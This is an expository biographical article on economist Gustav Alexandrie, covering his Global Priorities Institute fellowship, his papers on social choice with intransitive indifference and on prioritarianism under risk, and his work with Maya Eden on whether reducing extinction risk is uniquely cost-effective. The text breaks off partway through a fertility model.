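# Gustav Alexandrie: career and research in welfare economics

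## The research post at Oxford, to 2024

Gustav Alexandrie is an economist whose research spans economics and moral philosophy. Alexandrie's entry on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists Alexandrie as a doctoral student in economics at the University of Zurich. Before Zurich, Alexandrie was a predoctoral research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research institute at the University of Oxford that closed in July 2025. The fellowship was a junior, fixed-term post for assisting senior researchers and preparing for doctoral study. Alexandrie also wrote papers alone under the institute's name.

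### Welfare economics, social choice theory and longtermism

Welfare economics studies which states of society are better, given how well off people are in them. Suppose one policy leaves Ann with an income of 100 and Bob with 50, while another leaves each with 70. The first gives a larger total, 150 against 140, but the second leaves Bob, the poorer of the two, better off. Income data alone cannot settle which is better, because someone has to decide how much a gain to Bob should count against a loss to Ann. Maya Eden, the Zurich economist and Alexandrie's co-author on extinction risk, makes the general point in the UBS Center's *Can fair decisions be calculated?* (2026) that "economic policy issues are often ethical questions in disguise."

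Social choice theory is the formal study of how to combine individual preferences or welfare levels into one ranking for society. Researchers usually start with conditions that any acceptable ranking should meet, for example that a change is better for society if it is better for everyone. They then prove which rankings meet all the conditions, or that none does.

A well-known result of this kind is the economist John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955, which many read as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that ranks outcomes by adding up people's welfare. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing the most effective ways of doing good, Alexandrie objected to a post that took the theorem to support *total* utilitarianism. The theorem concerns a fixed set of people. As long as the number of people stays the same, total and average welfare rank every pair of outcomes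 alike, since the average is just the total divided by a constant. Once the number changes, they can rank outcomes differently. For example, twenty people at welfare level 4 have a higher total than ten people at level 5 (80 against 50) but a lower average (4 against 5). Alexandrie added that Harsanyi himself preferred the average view in such cases. The distinction matters for a topic like human extinction, which would affect the number of future people.

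Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In their report on 2020–21, staff at the Global Priorities Institute used a stronger version, roughly that the most cost-effective ways to do good lie in influencing the world thousands or even millions of years from now. The case rests largely on how many people may live in the future. In a paper listed in the report, Tyler John and William MacAskill point out that even if humanity lasted only as long as a typical species, it would have hundreds of thousands of years left, so people still to be born could outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. If their welfare counts as much as anyone's, a small improvement in their prospects adds up to a great deal of good.

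David Thorstad, then a postdoctoral fellow at GPI, disagreed. He argued that options good enough for the far future to outweigh all nearer concerns are rare, and that the case may be weaker still given how few of their options people are aware of.

### The institute and its predoctoral programme

GPI opened in 2018 to work on unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good from an impartial point of view. It began with philosophers and economists and later added psychologists. The institute had hired its first postdoctoral researchers by the end of 2018, but its first two full-time postdocs in economics, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, did not arrive until autumn 2020. It had 15 full-time researchers at the time of the 2020–21 report.

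The same report describes a plan for an edited book of essays on longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had commitments for 33 chapters, 29 of them from outside authors, and Oxford University Press had accepted the proposal. The book was published as *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) and includes the chapter by Alexandrie and Eden. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and the short history on its website gives no reason.

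The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) first announced its predoctoral programme in economics on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its staff saw many young people who had studied economics as undergraduates and were interested in the field, but few senior economists working on its basic questions, and they meant the programme to fill that gap. Fellows would spend one to two years in Oxford as research assistants to senior GPI researchers and to faculty in the university's Department of Economics. They would have a desk in the department and could attend seminars and, with approval, take an option course from the master's degree in economics. The stated aim was to get them into a leading doctoral programme. GPI expected to take about two fellows in the first year.

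Applicants needed a bachelor's or master's degree in economics or a similar subject, finished by spring 2019, and had to be planning an academic career in global priorities research, GPI's name for the study of how to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The ideal candidate also had a strong background in mathematics and analytic philosophy, had some research experience, and knew the effective altruism movement's thinking well. GPI discouraged people who planned to work in mainstream development economics or domestic policy analysis. It also thought theory would be more useful than data at this stage, because little existing data bears directly on effects over very long timescales. Alexandrie's later publications fit that preference. His two solo papers consist mainly of definitions and proofs, and his chapter with Eden relies on population models.

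The terms of the post varied slightly between rounds. One version of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) job description, *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, offers a two-year contract at £28,660 to £34,189 a year. The 2020 version offers one or two years, as the candidate prefers, at £29,176 to £34,804. Both place the post in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, although it was a job in economics. The programme did well by its own aim. GPI's closing history lists fourteen placements of former fellows, including Stanford, MIT, two at Chicago and one in Zurich, but it doesn't give the total number of fellows, so a success rate can't be calculated from it.

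### Dating the post

The firmest evidence for Alexandrie's time at Oxford is the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page, archived by the Internet Archive on 23 June 2022. It lists Alexandrie as a predoctoral research fellow in the economics team, alongside Luis Mota Freitas and Charlotte Siegmann. The other two members were the postdocs Fryxell and Tereick, so three of the five in-house economists were predoctoral fellows. Much of the senior expertise came from outside affiliates, including Eden, whom the page lists as a senior research affiliate.

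EconJobMarket, a recruitment site for economists, carried an advertisement for a fellow to start around September 2022. Alexandrie was already on the staff page by then, so was presumably hired in an earlier round. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023), which the journal received in April 2022 and accepted in July 2023, lists GPI as the author's affiliation. This is weaker evidence of employment than a staff list, since authors often keep the address where they did the work. A two-year contract that had begun by June 2022 would have ended by June 2024 unless GPI extended it. Alexandrie's public profiles give neither the starting date of the post nor a full list of earlier degrees.

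### Training and early research

In their bachelor's thesis in economics, *A Beef with Growth?*, Olsson and Alexandrie (2019) asked what happens to the number of farmed animals as countries get richer. Alexandrie's degree is very likely from Stockholm University. The thesis carries the course code EC6902, which also appears on the university's *Bachelor's Thesis in Economics* (2014), and Alexandrie has written on the forum about having been president of the effective altruism group there.

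Most earlier studies had measured meat by weight. Caroline Olsson and Alexandrie instead counted farmed animal life years, the years that animals spend on farms to supply one person's annual diet. The unit matters because someone who switches from beef to the same weight of chicken needs many more animals. The thesis quotes an estimate that an average American's yearly diet takes 3.3 life years of broiler chickens and only 0.1 of beef cattle. Using data from 155 countries for 1992 to 2013, Olsson and Alexandrie found that animal life years per person rise with income, but that the rise flattens as countries grow richer and may eventually reverse.

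These results are associations. The regressions account for fixed differences between countries and for shocks common to all countries in a given year, but something else that changes along with income could still explain the result. The conversion from kilograms to animals is another weakness, because the thesis adjusted it over time using American farm data. Alexandrie later raised a similar concern about another person's charts, commenting on the forum that such ratios have changed a lot in the United States and probably differ between countries too.

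Alexandrie continued to work on animal farming at Oxford. *Long-run Projections of Animal Agriculture*, a conference poster by Alexandrie, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), set out to project the consumption of animal products to 2050. It combines United Nations population forecasts, a model of income growth in which poorer countries catch up, and an estimate of how consumption responds to income, which economists call an elasticity. An elasticity of 0.8 means that a 1% rise in income goes with a 0.8% rise in consumption. To keep the projections from growing implausibly large, the team capped consumption per person at the highest level any country has reached so far.

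The estimated elasticities varied widely with the regression used. In the simplest regression, the elasticity is 0.80 for poultry and 0.04 for beef, which would mean that growth adds chickens but hardly any cattle. When the team gave larger economies more weight and allowed for differences between world regions, poultry fell to 0.35 and beef rose to 0.41. The team describes the results as preliminary on the poster, which is fair given how much the estimates changed. Kevin Kuruc, like Eden, was a senior research affiliate of GPI.

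Alexandrie's one older publication, *Surveillance cameras and crime* (2017), is from a different field. It reviewed randomized and natural experiments on whether cameras reduce crime. Alexandrie was director of research at the time at Säkerhet för Näringsliv och Samhälle (roughly, "security for business and society"), a Swedish organisation.

By the time of the Oxford post, Alexandrie's stated interests had become much more theoretical. An undated self-description on PhilPeople from the GPI period lists decision theory, social choice, formal epistemology and normative ethics, but not animal farming. Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, and formal epistemology uses tools such as probability to study what it is reasonable to believe. Normative ethics asks what is good and what people ought to do.

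### Maya Eden

Eden came to these questions from macroeconomics. According to the UBS Center's profile, *Prof. Maya Eden*, she received her doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011, spent six years as an economist in the World Bank's research group, and moved to Brandeis University in 2017, becoming an associate professor there in 2022. She is now professor of economics at the University of Zurich, according to the UBS Center's article of April 2026. She arrived there in July 2024 according to the profile, but in June according to Le Goff (2025), *Maya Eden joins us as affiliated professor*. Eden writes on her website that she is on leave from Brandeis.

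Two strands of Eden's research are relevant to her work with Alexandrie. One is discounting, which means giving future benefits less weight the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in a century counts for about 14 today, and one that arrives in a thousand years counts for practically nothing. Anyone who accepts such a rate for human welfare has in effect rejected longtermism, whatever the facts about the future. GPI's list of publications includes Eden's article on discounting, "The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate" (*Econometrica*, 2023).

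The other strand is population, on which GPI also lists a 2024 working paper by Eden and Kuruc about how population size and income per person are related in the long run. Eden has since won a European Research Council grant for a project on non-utilitarian perspectives on population policy. A PhilJobs listing, *Postdoc*, advertises a position on the ethics of fertility policy, funded by that grant and starting in August 2026.

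Maya Eden's work on taxation shows the method most plainly. In the University of Zurich's *Five questions for Maya Eden*, she describes starting from two principles: a change that raises everyone's well-being is an improvement, and policy should treat everyone's income uniformly. Under the second principle, 100 francs for Ann and 50 for Bob is as good as the reverse. From these principles she derives a formula for the best amount of redistribution, whose parameters economists can estimate from surveys of consumer spending. The formula depends heavily on the second principle, which does not allow for the possibility that Bob is ill and needs more money than Ann to live equally well. Eden recommends that principle only as a natural starting point in many situations. In the same interview, she named GPI's research as probably the biggest inspiration for her work.

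### Publications

Alexandrie has three publications in welfare economics and philosophy. The details of the two articles come from Alexandrie's entry in RePEc, an index of economics research.

- November 2023, in *Social Choice and Welfare* (volume 61, pages 919–936): "Two Impossibility Results for Social Choice under Individual Indifference Intransitivity".
- July 2024, in *Economics and Philosophy* (volume 40, pages 419–433): "Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?" The journal put it online in 2023.
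- 2025, in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press), with Eden as co-author: "Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models". GPI's own list dates the chapter to 2023.

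## Two papers on ranking social outcomes, 2023

Alexandrie's two solo papers appeared online within four months of each other in 2023. In each, he takes conditions that look hard to reject and checks whether a ranking of social outcomes can meet them all. The first is about people who cannot tell similar options apart, and the second about outcomes that depend on chance.

### Indifference that does not carry over

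Suppose Ann likes a warm office but cannot feel a difference of less than one degree. She is indifferent between 20.0 and 20.6 degrees, and between 20.6 and 21.2, but she prefers 21.2 to 20.0 because she can feel that difference. Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, meaning that anyone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Ann's indifference is reasonable, but it is intransitive. Psychologists call the smallest change a person can detect the just-noticeable difference. Because everyone has such thresholds, the economists Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) regard models with intransitive indifference as more realistic descriptions of consumer choice.

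Under the Strong Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. This can produce a cycle when people don't notice every difference between outcomes. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl each notice only one of the differences between three outcomes. Ann prefers *a* to *b*, Bob prefers *b* to *c*, and Carl prefers *c* to *a*. Strong Pareto then ranks *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, so whichever outcome society picks, another is better. Alexandrie's *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity* (2023) uses a cycle of this kind and then considers three conditions weaker than Strong Pareto.

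In the paper's setup, each person receives a bundle and cares only about their own. "Society's preference" means the ranking the theorist is trying to construct.

- **Consistency:** if two outcomes differ only in what one person gets, society's preference between them matches that person's, including when the person is indifferent.
- **Indifference Agglomeration:** if society is indifferent to a change in Ann's bundle and to a change in Bob's, taken one at a time, it is indifferent to both changes together.
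- **Weak Majority Preference:** society prefers what the majority prefers, as long as nobody prefers the opposite. In the two-person proofs, one person with a preference is enough if the other is indifferent.

Consistency is incompatible with Indifference Agglomeration (Theorem 1) and with Weak Majority Preference (Theorem 2). Both theorems hold for any finite group of two or more people, provided that each person has at least one trio of options like Ann's temperatures.

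The first clash is easier to see. Suppose Ann and Bob work in separate offices, each at a low, middle or high temperature (20.0, 20.6 or 21.2), and both start at low. By Consistency, moving Ann to high is an improvement, and so is then moving Bob to high. Both-high is therefore two improvements above both-low. But neither of them notices a move from low to middle, or from middle to high. By Consistency and Indifference Agglomeration, society is then indifferent between both-middle and both-low, and between both-middle and both-high, even though those two outcomes are two improvements apart.

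A society with fully transitive preferences could not rank outcomes like that, but the theorems assume much less. Besides completeness (society can compare any two outcomes), they require only one of two properties, both of which allow intransitive indifference. One is semi-transitivity, which means that if *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*, then *a* is better than anything that ties with *c*. This rules out the ladder, because both-high would have to be better than both-middle.

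The other is the interval-order property: if *a* is better than *b*, *b* ties with *c*, and *c* is better than *d*, then *a* is better than *d*. This property gives a short proof of Theorem 2. In the notation used here, Ann's temperature comes first.

1. High-low beats low-middle, because Ann notices the difference and Bob doesn't (Weak Majority Preference).
2. Low-middle ties with low-high, because only Bob's office changes and he doesn't notice (Consistency).
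3. Low-high beats middle-low, because Bob notices and Ann doesn't (Weak Majority Preference).
4. So high-low beats middle-low, by the interval-order property. Yet these two differ only in Ann's office, by an amount she cannot feel, and Consistency makes them tie.

The theorems already allow society to have its own thresholds, so it would not help to reply that society need not be more discerning than its members.

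### Just-noticeable differences as a unit of welfare

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known in social choice, concerns procedures for deriving a social ordering from people's preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Arrow proved that no such procedure meets a short list of seemingly modest requirements. One common way to avoid this result is to also compare how much different people gain or lose, but it is difficult to find a unit for the comparison.

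The just-noticeable difference has long been proposed as a unit for comparing people's welfare. Jeremy Bentham suggested that the faintest pleasure anyone can distinguish should count as one, and Francis Edgeworth (in 1881) and Yew-Kwang Ng (in 1975) took up the approach. It counts a barely noticeable improvement for Ann as much as one for Bob. But the thresholds that supply the unit also make indifference intransitive, so both theorems apply. Alexandrie concludes that any attempt to derive society's preferences this way must violate at least one of the three axioms, which earlier writers on the subject had endorsed, sometimes in combination. Keeping Consistency means giving up both of the others.

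In a simple version of the approach, one degree counts as one unit of welfare, and society adds up the units and ignores any total difference smaller than one. This respects Consistency but breaks Indifference Agglomeration. If Ann and Bob both go from low to middle, the total rises by 1.2 units, so society prefers a change that neither of them can feel. It also breaks Weak Majority Preference. If Ann goes from low to high while Bob slips from middle to low, the net gain is only 0.6 units, so society is indifferent, although Ann wants the change and Bob doesn't mind it.

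The alternative is to drop society's threshold and count every fraction of a unit. Society would then prefer 20.6 degrees for Ann to 20.0 even though she is indifferent, which violates Consistency. A defender could say that Ann has an underlying preference too slight for her to notice. The philosopher Lars Bergström suggested instead that a change in well-being must be noticeable to count. The choice between the axioms therefore depends largely on whether unfelt differences in welfare are real, which a proof about rankings cannot establish.

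In the acknowledgements, Alexandrie thanks Argenziano, Gilboa and Ng, whose approach the paper tests, and adds that he completed the final version at Holywell Cemetery in Oxford, where Edgeworth is buried. In mid-2025, the University of Zurich's repository entry for *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity* listed one citation in Scopus and one in Web of Science.

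### Prioritarianism and risk

The second paper, *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, sets thresholds aside. It takes for granted that well-being comes in precise amounts that one can compare between people. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. In its standard form, it ranks outcomes by the sum

f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ),

where uᵢ is the well-being of person *i* and f is strictly increasing and strictly concave. More well-being always adds to the sum, but each further unit adds less. With the square root as f, raising someone from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the sum, and so does raising someone from 36 to 49. A gain of 5 for the first person counts as much as a gain of 13 for the second.

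Two conditions distinguish prioritarianism from utilitarianism and many forms of egalitarianism. Under the Pigou-Dalton condition, moving a unit of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the recipient is still worse off afterwards. Utilitarians disagree, because they add up well-being without weights. Under Separability, which outcome is better does not depend on how well off unaffected people are. Many egalitarians reject this, because they care how people compare with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) quotes an analogy from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who made the view prominent in a 1991 lecture. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

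The formula ranks outcomes that are certain, but most real choices are between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The standard way to rank lotteries is expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. For social choices, the number measures how good the outcome is for society. If that number is the prioritarian sum itself, the result is ex-post prioritarianism.

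This leads to a well-known difficulty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets 80 and which gets 20. Each person's expected well-being is 50. With the square root as f, the toss scores about 13.4 however the coin lands. Giving each person 49 for certain scores 14, so it ranks higher, although both people have higher expected well-being under the toss. Many prioritarians accept this, and they can naturally defend it because the toss is certain to leave one person far worse off than the other.

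### Ord's counterexample

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism*, gave a case where that excuse does not apply. Lottery *p* gives two people 4 each if a coin lands heads and 100 each if it lands tails. Lottery *p′* gives one of them 36 and the other 49 for sure. Both people have a higher expectation under *p* (52 each), and *p* leaves them equal whatever happens. Yet ex-post prioritarianism with square-root weighting ranks *p* lower, because *p* scores ½(2 + 2) + ½(10 + 10) = 12 and *p′* scores 6 + 7 = 13.

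Ord shows how to build such a case with any strictly concave f, not just the square root. If f is the logarithm to base 2, for instance, the numbers 1, 4, 8 and 16 can replace 4, 36, 49 and 100.

Alexandrie turns the case into a general condition called Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism. Under this condition, *p* must be socially better than *p′* if everyone has a higher expectation under *p*, *p* always ends in perfect equality while *p′* always ends in inequality, and expectations are equal under *p* but unequal under *p′*. This is weaker than requiring society to favour whatever raises everyone's expectation, so it is harder for a prioritarian to reject.

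Ex-post prioritarians go wrong here because they use f to give priority both to the people who are worse off within an outcome and to the worse outcomes. Their method gives a coin toss between 4 and 100 for both people a score of 12, the same as a certain 36 for both. That is 16 below the toss's expectation of 52. This aversion to risk lowers the value of *p* so much that *p′* ranks higher despite its inequality.

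One response is to apply f to each person's expected well-being and then add the results, which gives ex-ante prioritarianism. Ord grants that his case does not apply to this view. But it ranks the toss between 80 and 20 above a certain 49 for each person, even though prioritarians rank the certain outcome above either result of the toss. That is a serious drawback for anyone drawn to expected utility theory.

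### Removing the aversion to risk

Alexandrie points out that expected utility theory does not require the social utility of an outcome to be the prioritarian sum. Any strictly increasing transformation of the sum ranks outcomes in the same order, but different transformations can rank lotteries over them differently, so there are many ways to combine prioritarianism with expected utility theory.

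The expected equally distributed equivalent (EEDE) version of prioritarianism ranks lotteries by the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual outcome if everyone had it. This level is the inverse of f applied to the average of the f-values. If f is the square root, for example, well-being levels of 36 and 49 have an average f-value of 6.5, and squaring that gives 42.25. The economist Marc Fleurbaey had discussed this approach in 2010, but Alexandrie argues that writers on prioritarianism often overlooked it.

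| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Ex-post score | EEDE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 4 and 4 | 100 and 100 | 12 | 52 |
| *p′* | 36 and 49 | 36 and 49 | 13 | 42.25 |

The ranking reverses because the inverse of f undoes the curvature between outcomes but not within them. When everyone is equal, the equivalent is the level they share, so the value of *p* is its expectation, 52. When people are unequal, the equivalent falls below their average. In *p′* the average is 42.5, and inequality lowers the equivalent by a quarter of a unit.

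The same reasoning proves Alexandrie's Proposition 1, that this version always satisfies Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism. The equal lottery's score equals each person's expectation. The unequal lottery has a lower average expectation, and its score is lower still. The older difficulty remains, however, because the toss between 80 and 20 has an equivalent of 45 either way, so a certain 49 for each person still ranks above it.

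In *Prioritarianism* (2019), the legal scholar Matthew Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug replied to Ord that prioritarians attach no intrinsic weight to inequality. They found it unclear why the inequality in Ord's case should add anything to the familiar complaint about expectations.

Alexandrie considers two readings of the reply and rejects both. On the first, nobody need worry about a counterexample involving something their theory ignores. But utilitarians could then dismiss the objection that they prefer slightly more than 2 for one person and 0 for another to 1 for each. On the second, Ord's condition assumes that prioritarianism is false. But Proposition 1 shows that the condition is compatible with every axiom Adler and Holtug use to define the view. The second answer is stronger because it follows from a proof. Alexandrie also takes from Ord the point that many prioritarians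 started out preferring more equal distributions and adopted the view to explain that preference.

### What the EEDE version gives up

Whether Alexandrie has rescued prioritarianism depends on whether the EEDE version counts as prioritarian. It does not under the definition that the philosopher David McCarthy developed in *The Priority View* (2017), which requires two principles about risk. Alexandrie restates these principles in simpler form.

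Under the Priority Principle, when everyone is equally well off, more for everyone is better, and getting the middle amount for certain is better than an even chance of the two extremes. Giving both people 52 for certain is therefore better than the toss between 4 and 100. The EEDE version ranks the two as equally good. Proposition 2 generalises the conflict. If 52 each for certain is strictly better than the toss, then so is some slightly lower and slightly unequal outcome, perhaps 51.9 and 51.8. But everyone expects more from the toss, which is also perfectly equal, so Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism requires the opposite ranking. The only further assumption is continuity, which means that very small changes in well-being do not overturn a strict ranking.

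The other principle, Anteriority, makes two lotteries equally good if each person has the same chance of each level of well-being in both. The economist Roger Myerson supplied the standard test. In one lottery, a coin toss determines whether two people both get 0 or both get 1. In the other, it determines which person gets 0 and which gets 1. Each person has an even chance of 0 or 1 in both cases, so the lotteries are equally good under Anteriority. But with the square root as f, their EEDE scores are 0.5 and 0.25.

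Proposition 3 is that no prioritarian in the standard sense can combine Anteriority with Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism, given continuity and expected utility theory. The proof doubles Myerson's stakes, to 0 and 2. By Anteriority, the equal toss is as good as the unequal one, which is as good as a certain 0 for one person and 2 for the other. A prioritarian ranks that outcome below 1 each, and therefore below 0.99 and 0.98. But Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism ranks the equal toss, which has an expectation of 1 for each person, above 0.99 and 0.98.

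McCarthy had reasons for building risk into the definition. Pigou-Dalton transfers need units of well-being, and there is more than one way to get them. One can ask people how strongly they prefer one thing to another, or infer a scale from the gambles they accept, and there is evidence that the two scales differ. A ranking could then be utilitarian on one scale and prioritarian on the other, so McCarthy doubts that intuitions about moving "a unit" are reliable. As for Anteriority, he derives it from Parfit's remark that on the priority view it does not matter how well off people are relative to one another. Since Parfit coined the term, McCarthy thinks any definition must largely defer to him. (McCarthy goes on to argue that the priority view, so defined, is false.)

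Alexandrie appeals to Parfit too, arguing that Pigou-Dalton is the more natural core principle because Parfit's 1991 lecture was about distribution between people and did not mention risk. Someone who doubts the units has a reason to reject Pigou-Dalton, but need not remove it from the definition of the view. Alexandrie concedes that the case for Anteriority has some force but, following Fleurbaey, notes another difference between Myerson's lotteries. Only the equal one offers a chance that nobody ends up with 0, and a person could value that chance without comparing people with one another. Alexandrie also grants that those who accept McCarthy's definition can justify tolerating Ord's case better than Adler and Holtug could.

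The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, published after the paper, compares the same three versions under risk. It does not list Alexandrie's paper, but it identifies another problem with the EEDE version, which is that it violates Separability for lotteries. Suppose Ann can have either a guaranteed 49 or a coin toss between 4 and 100, and neither choice affects Bob. If Bob's level is 1, the toss scores higher, 16.25 against 16. If his level is 100, the guaranteed 49 scores higher, 72.25 against 68. Which option is best for Ann to receive therefore depends on how well off Bob is. This seems more damaging than the breach of Anteriority, because Parfit's altitude analogy was meant to convey independence from other people's levels.

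The EEDE version does avoid another objection in the same entry, which the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised against prioritarianism from an egalitarian standpoint. Someone will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and must choose a treatment before knowing which. One treatment leads to a well-being of 4 or 7, and the other to 2 or 10. Ex-post prioritarianism with the square root favours the first, even though the second has the higher expectation, 6 against 5.5. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this ignores the person's own good reason to choose the second. The EEDE and ex-ante versions both avoid the objection because they decide a one-person case like this by the person's own expectation.

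All of this assumes, as Alexandrie, Ord and many prioritarians do, that a lottery is better for someone exactly when it gives them a higher expected well-being. Suppose instead that risk is bad for people in itself, and that the expected square root of well-being measures how good a lottery is for them. In Ord's case, *p* is then worth 6 to each person, while *p′* is worth 6 to one and 7 to the other. Nobody is better off with *p*, so the ex-post prioritarian can choose *p′* without going against anyone's interests.

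## The argument with Maya Eden about extinction risk, 2023 to 2025

Alexandrie takes the number of people as given in both solo papers. The work with Maya Eden is about how many people will ever live, and whether that makes preventing human extinction the best use of a donor's money. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), the working paper behind their 2025 chapter, starts from a comparison by Derek Parfit.

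### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes, described in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit* as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a larger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. They are right if only people alive today count. In a population of 8 billion, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill only 80 million more.

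Parfit argued that the order reverses once all generations count equally. The survivors of the 99% war could have descendants for as long as Earth stays habitable, which he put at a billion years or more, and extinction would prevent all those lives. Civilisation so far would be a tiny fraction of that possible history.

Other writers have since used this reasoning to argue for spending on asteroid detection, climate policy and pandemic prevention. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist Andrew Leigh similarly says that extinction differs from wars and depressions because it leaves nobody to rebuild. He allows that a severe enough catastrophe might also rule out recovery.

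Alexandrie and Eden grant the ethical premises of this case. They assume that each good life adds the same value no matter when it is lived, and that most lives will be lived in the far future. Someone who prefers average to total welfare might object to the first assumption. Alexandrie and Eden cite a result by Tarsney and Thomas that such views support much the same choices in practice as the total view if enough people exist whom the choice does not affect.

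Their challenge is to two empirical assumptions:

- **Recovery:** after any catastrophe short of extinction, population returns to its earlier path.
- **Priority of saving lives:** the most cost-effective way to raise the long-run population is to save lives, rather than, say, to change norms about family size or add natural resources.

If both hold, reducing extinction risk takes priority. Saving lives is the best way to raise the long-run population, and under Recovery it has a lasting effect only when it prevents extinction.

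### The long-term value ratio

Alexandrie and Eden compare catastrophes of different sizes by modeling a donor who cares about all generations in a world whose policymakers care only about the present one. The policymakers divide a fixed budget among several risks. If they spend mᵢ on preventing event *i*, it occurs with probability Cᵢ(mᵢ). This probability falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

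Let U be the number of current lives as a share of what it would be without a catastrophe. Then U₀ = 1, and Uᵢ = 0.9 if event *i* kills 10% of people. Policymakers get the most from their budget when the last dollar saves the same expected number of current lives on every risk. If it saved more on one risk than another, they could do better by moving money. At the best split, therefore,

Cᵢ′(mᵢ\*)(Uᵢ − U₀) = λ for every event *i*.

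Here mᵢ\* is the spending they choose, Cᵢ′ is the change in probability from one more dollar, and λ is the return that all the risks share.

The donor counts current and future lives together. Call that total W, again as a share of the baseline. A dollar from the donor is worth Cᵢ′(mᵢ\*)(Wᵢ − W₀). Substituting λ/(Uᵢ − U₀) for Cᵢ′, from the policymakers' condition, turns this into

λ × (Wᵢ − W₀)/(Uᵢ − U₀).

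Since λ is the same for every risk, the donor only has to compare the fractions, which Alexandrie and Eden call long-term value ratios. The ratio is the percentage of all current and future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe, divided by the percentage of current lives that would be lost. For extinction, both percentages are 100%, so the ratio is 1.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexandrie illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that kills 10% of people. The figures for all lives in this table are hypothetical.

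| Catastrophe | Current lives lost | All lives lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% die, population partly recovers | 10% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 10% die, no recovery | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 10% die, loss grows over time | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |

(One sentence in the forum summary has the ratios for recovery and amplification the wrong way round.)

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity can score as high as one that kills everyone, because policymakers have already adjusted their spending to the death tolls. Suppose their last million dollars on preventing extinction lowers its probability by one in a billion, which saves 8 of today's 8 billion people in expectation. Their last million on preventing the 10% catastrophe must also save 8, so it must lower that probability by ten in a billion. With the same money, a donor can therefore reduce the risk of the smaller catastrophe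 by ten times as much, which makes up for its smaller death toll unless the losses grow or shrink over time.

The donor therefore doesn't need to estimate how likely each catastrophe is or how much it costs to prevent. This relies on the strong assumption that governments spend something on every risk and divide the money well by their own standards. Alexandrie and Eden also ignore the possibility that governments cut their own spending when the donor contributes.

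### Three models of fertility

Alexandrie and Eden consider a pure population shock, such as a pandemic that kills half the world's people and leaves everything else intact. Each surviving farmer would have twice as much land and each factory worker twice as many machines, so standard economics predicts higher wages and more wealth per person. Living standards seem to have risen after the Black Death, although historians disagree about how much workers gained and how much of the gain was due to the fall in population. Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have.

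In the social determinants model, families aim for a size set by social norms, regardless of wages. If a catastrophe kills half the population, later generations stay at half the size they would have been for as long as the norms last. A catastrophe of any size therefore scores 1, the same as extinction. This overturns Parfit's ranking. If a 99% catastrophe leaves every later generation at 1% of the size it would have been, it prevents 99% of all future lives, and extinction would prevent only the remaining 1%.

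The Malthusian model gives the opposite result. Natural resources limit the population, and people have more children when they are richer (an income effect). After a catastrophe, each survivor has more land and a higher income, so births exceed deaths until the population returns to its limit. If nearly all future generations live after that point, the ratio is close to zero. Alexandrie and Eden use "Malthusian" for any model with a binding resource limit. People in such a model need not be poor, although Thomas Malthus believed they would be.

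This model is the only one of the three that clearly supports Recovery, but it undermines the other assumption, Priority of saving lives. If farmland limits the population, a permanent 1% increase in farmland permanently raises the population by 1%. Preventing the permanent loss of farmland therefore scores 1, the same as preventing extinction.

Much the same is true on a cosmic scale, because the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range each year. Speeding up space settlement could therefore raise the final population and, in principle, even score above 1. But Alexandrie and Eden note that earlier work generally found reducing extinction risk far more cost-effective than speeding up settlement.

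The third model comes from the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, and it is the standard tool for studying how economic conditions affect modern fertility. It has no fixed resources, because people can build more of every kind of capital. Parents care about their own consumption, the number of their children and how well off each child will be:

uₜ = cₜ^σ + α · nₜ^(1−ε) · uₜ₊₁

In this equation, c is the parent's consumption, n is the number of children, uₜ₊₁ is the welfare of each child, and α is how much parents value children. Both exponents lie between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of consumption and each extra child adds less than the one before.

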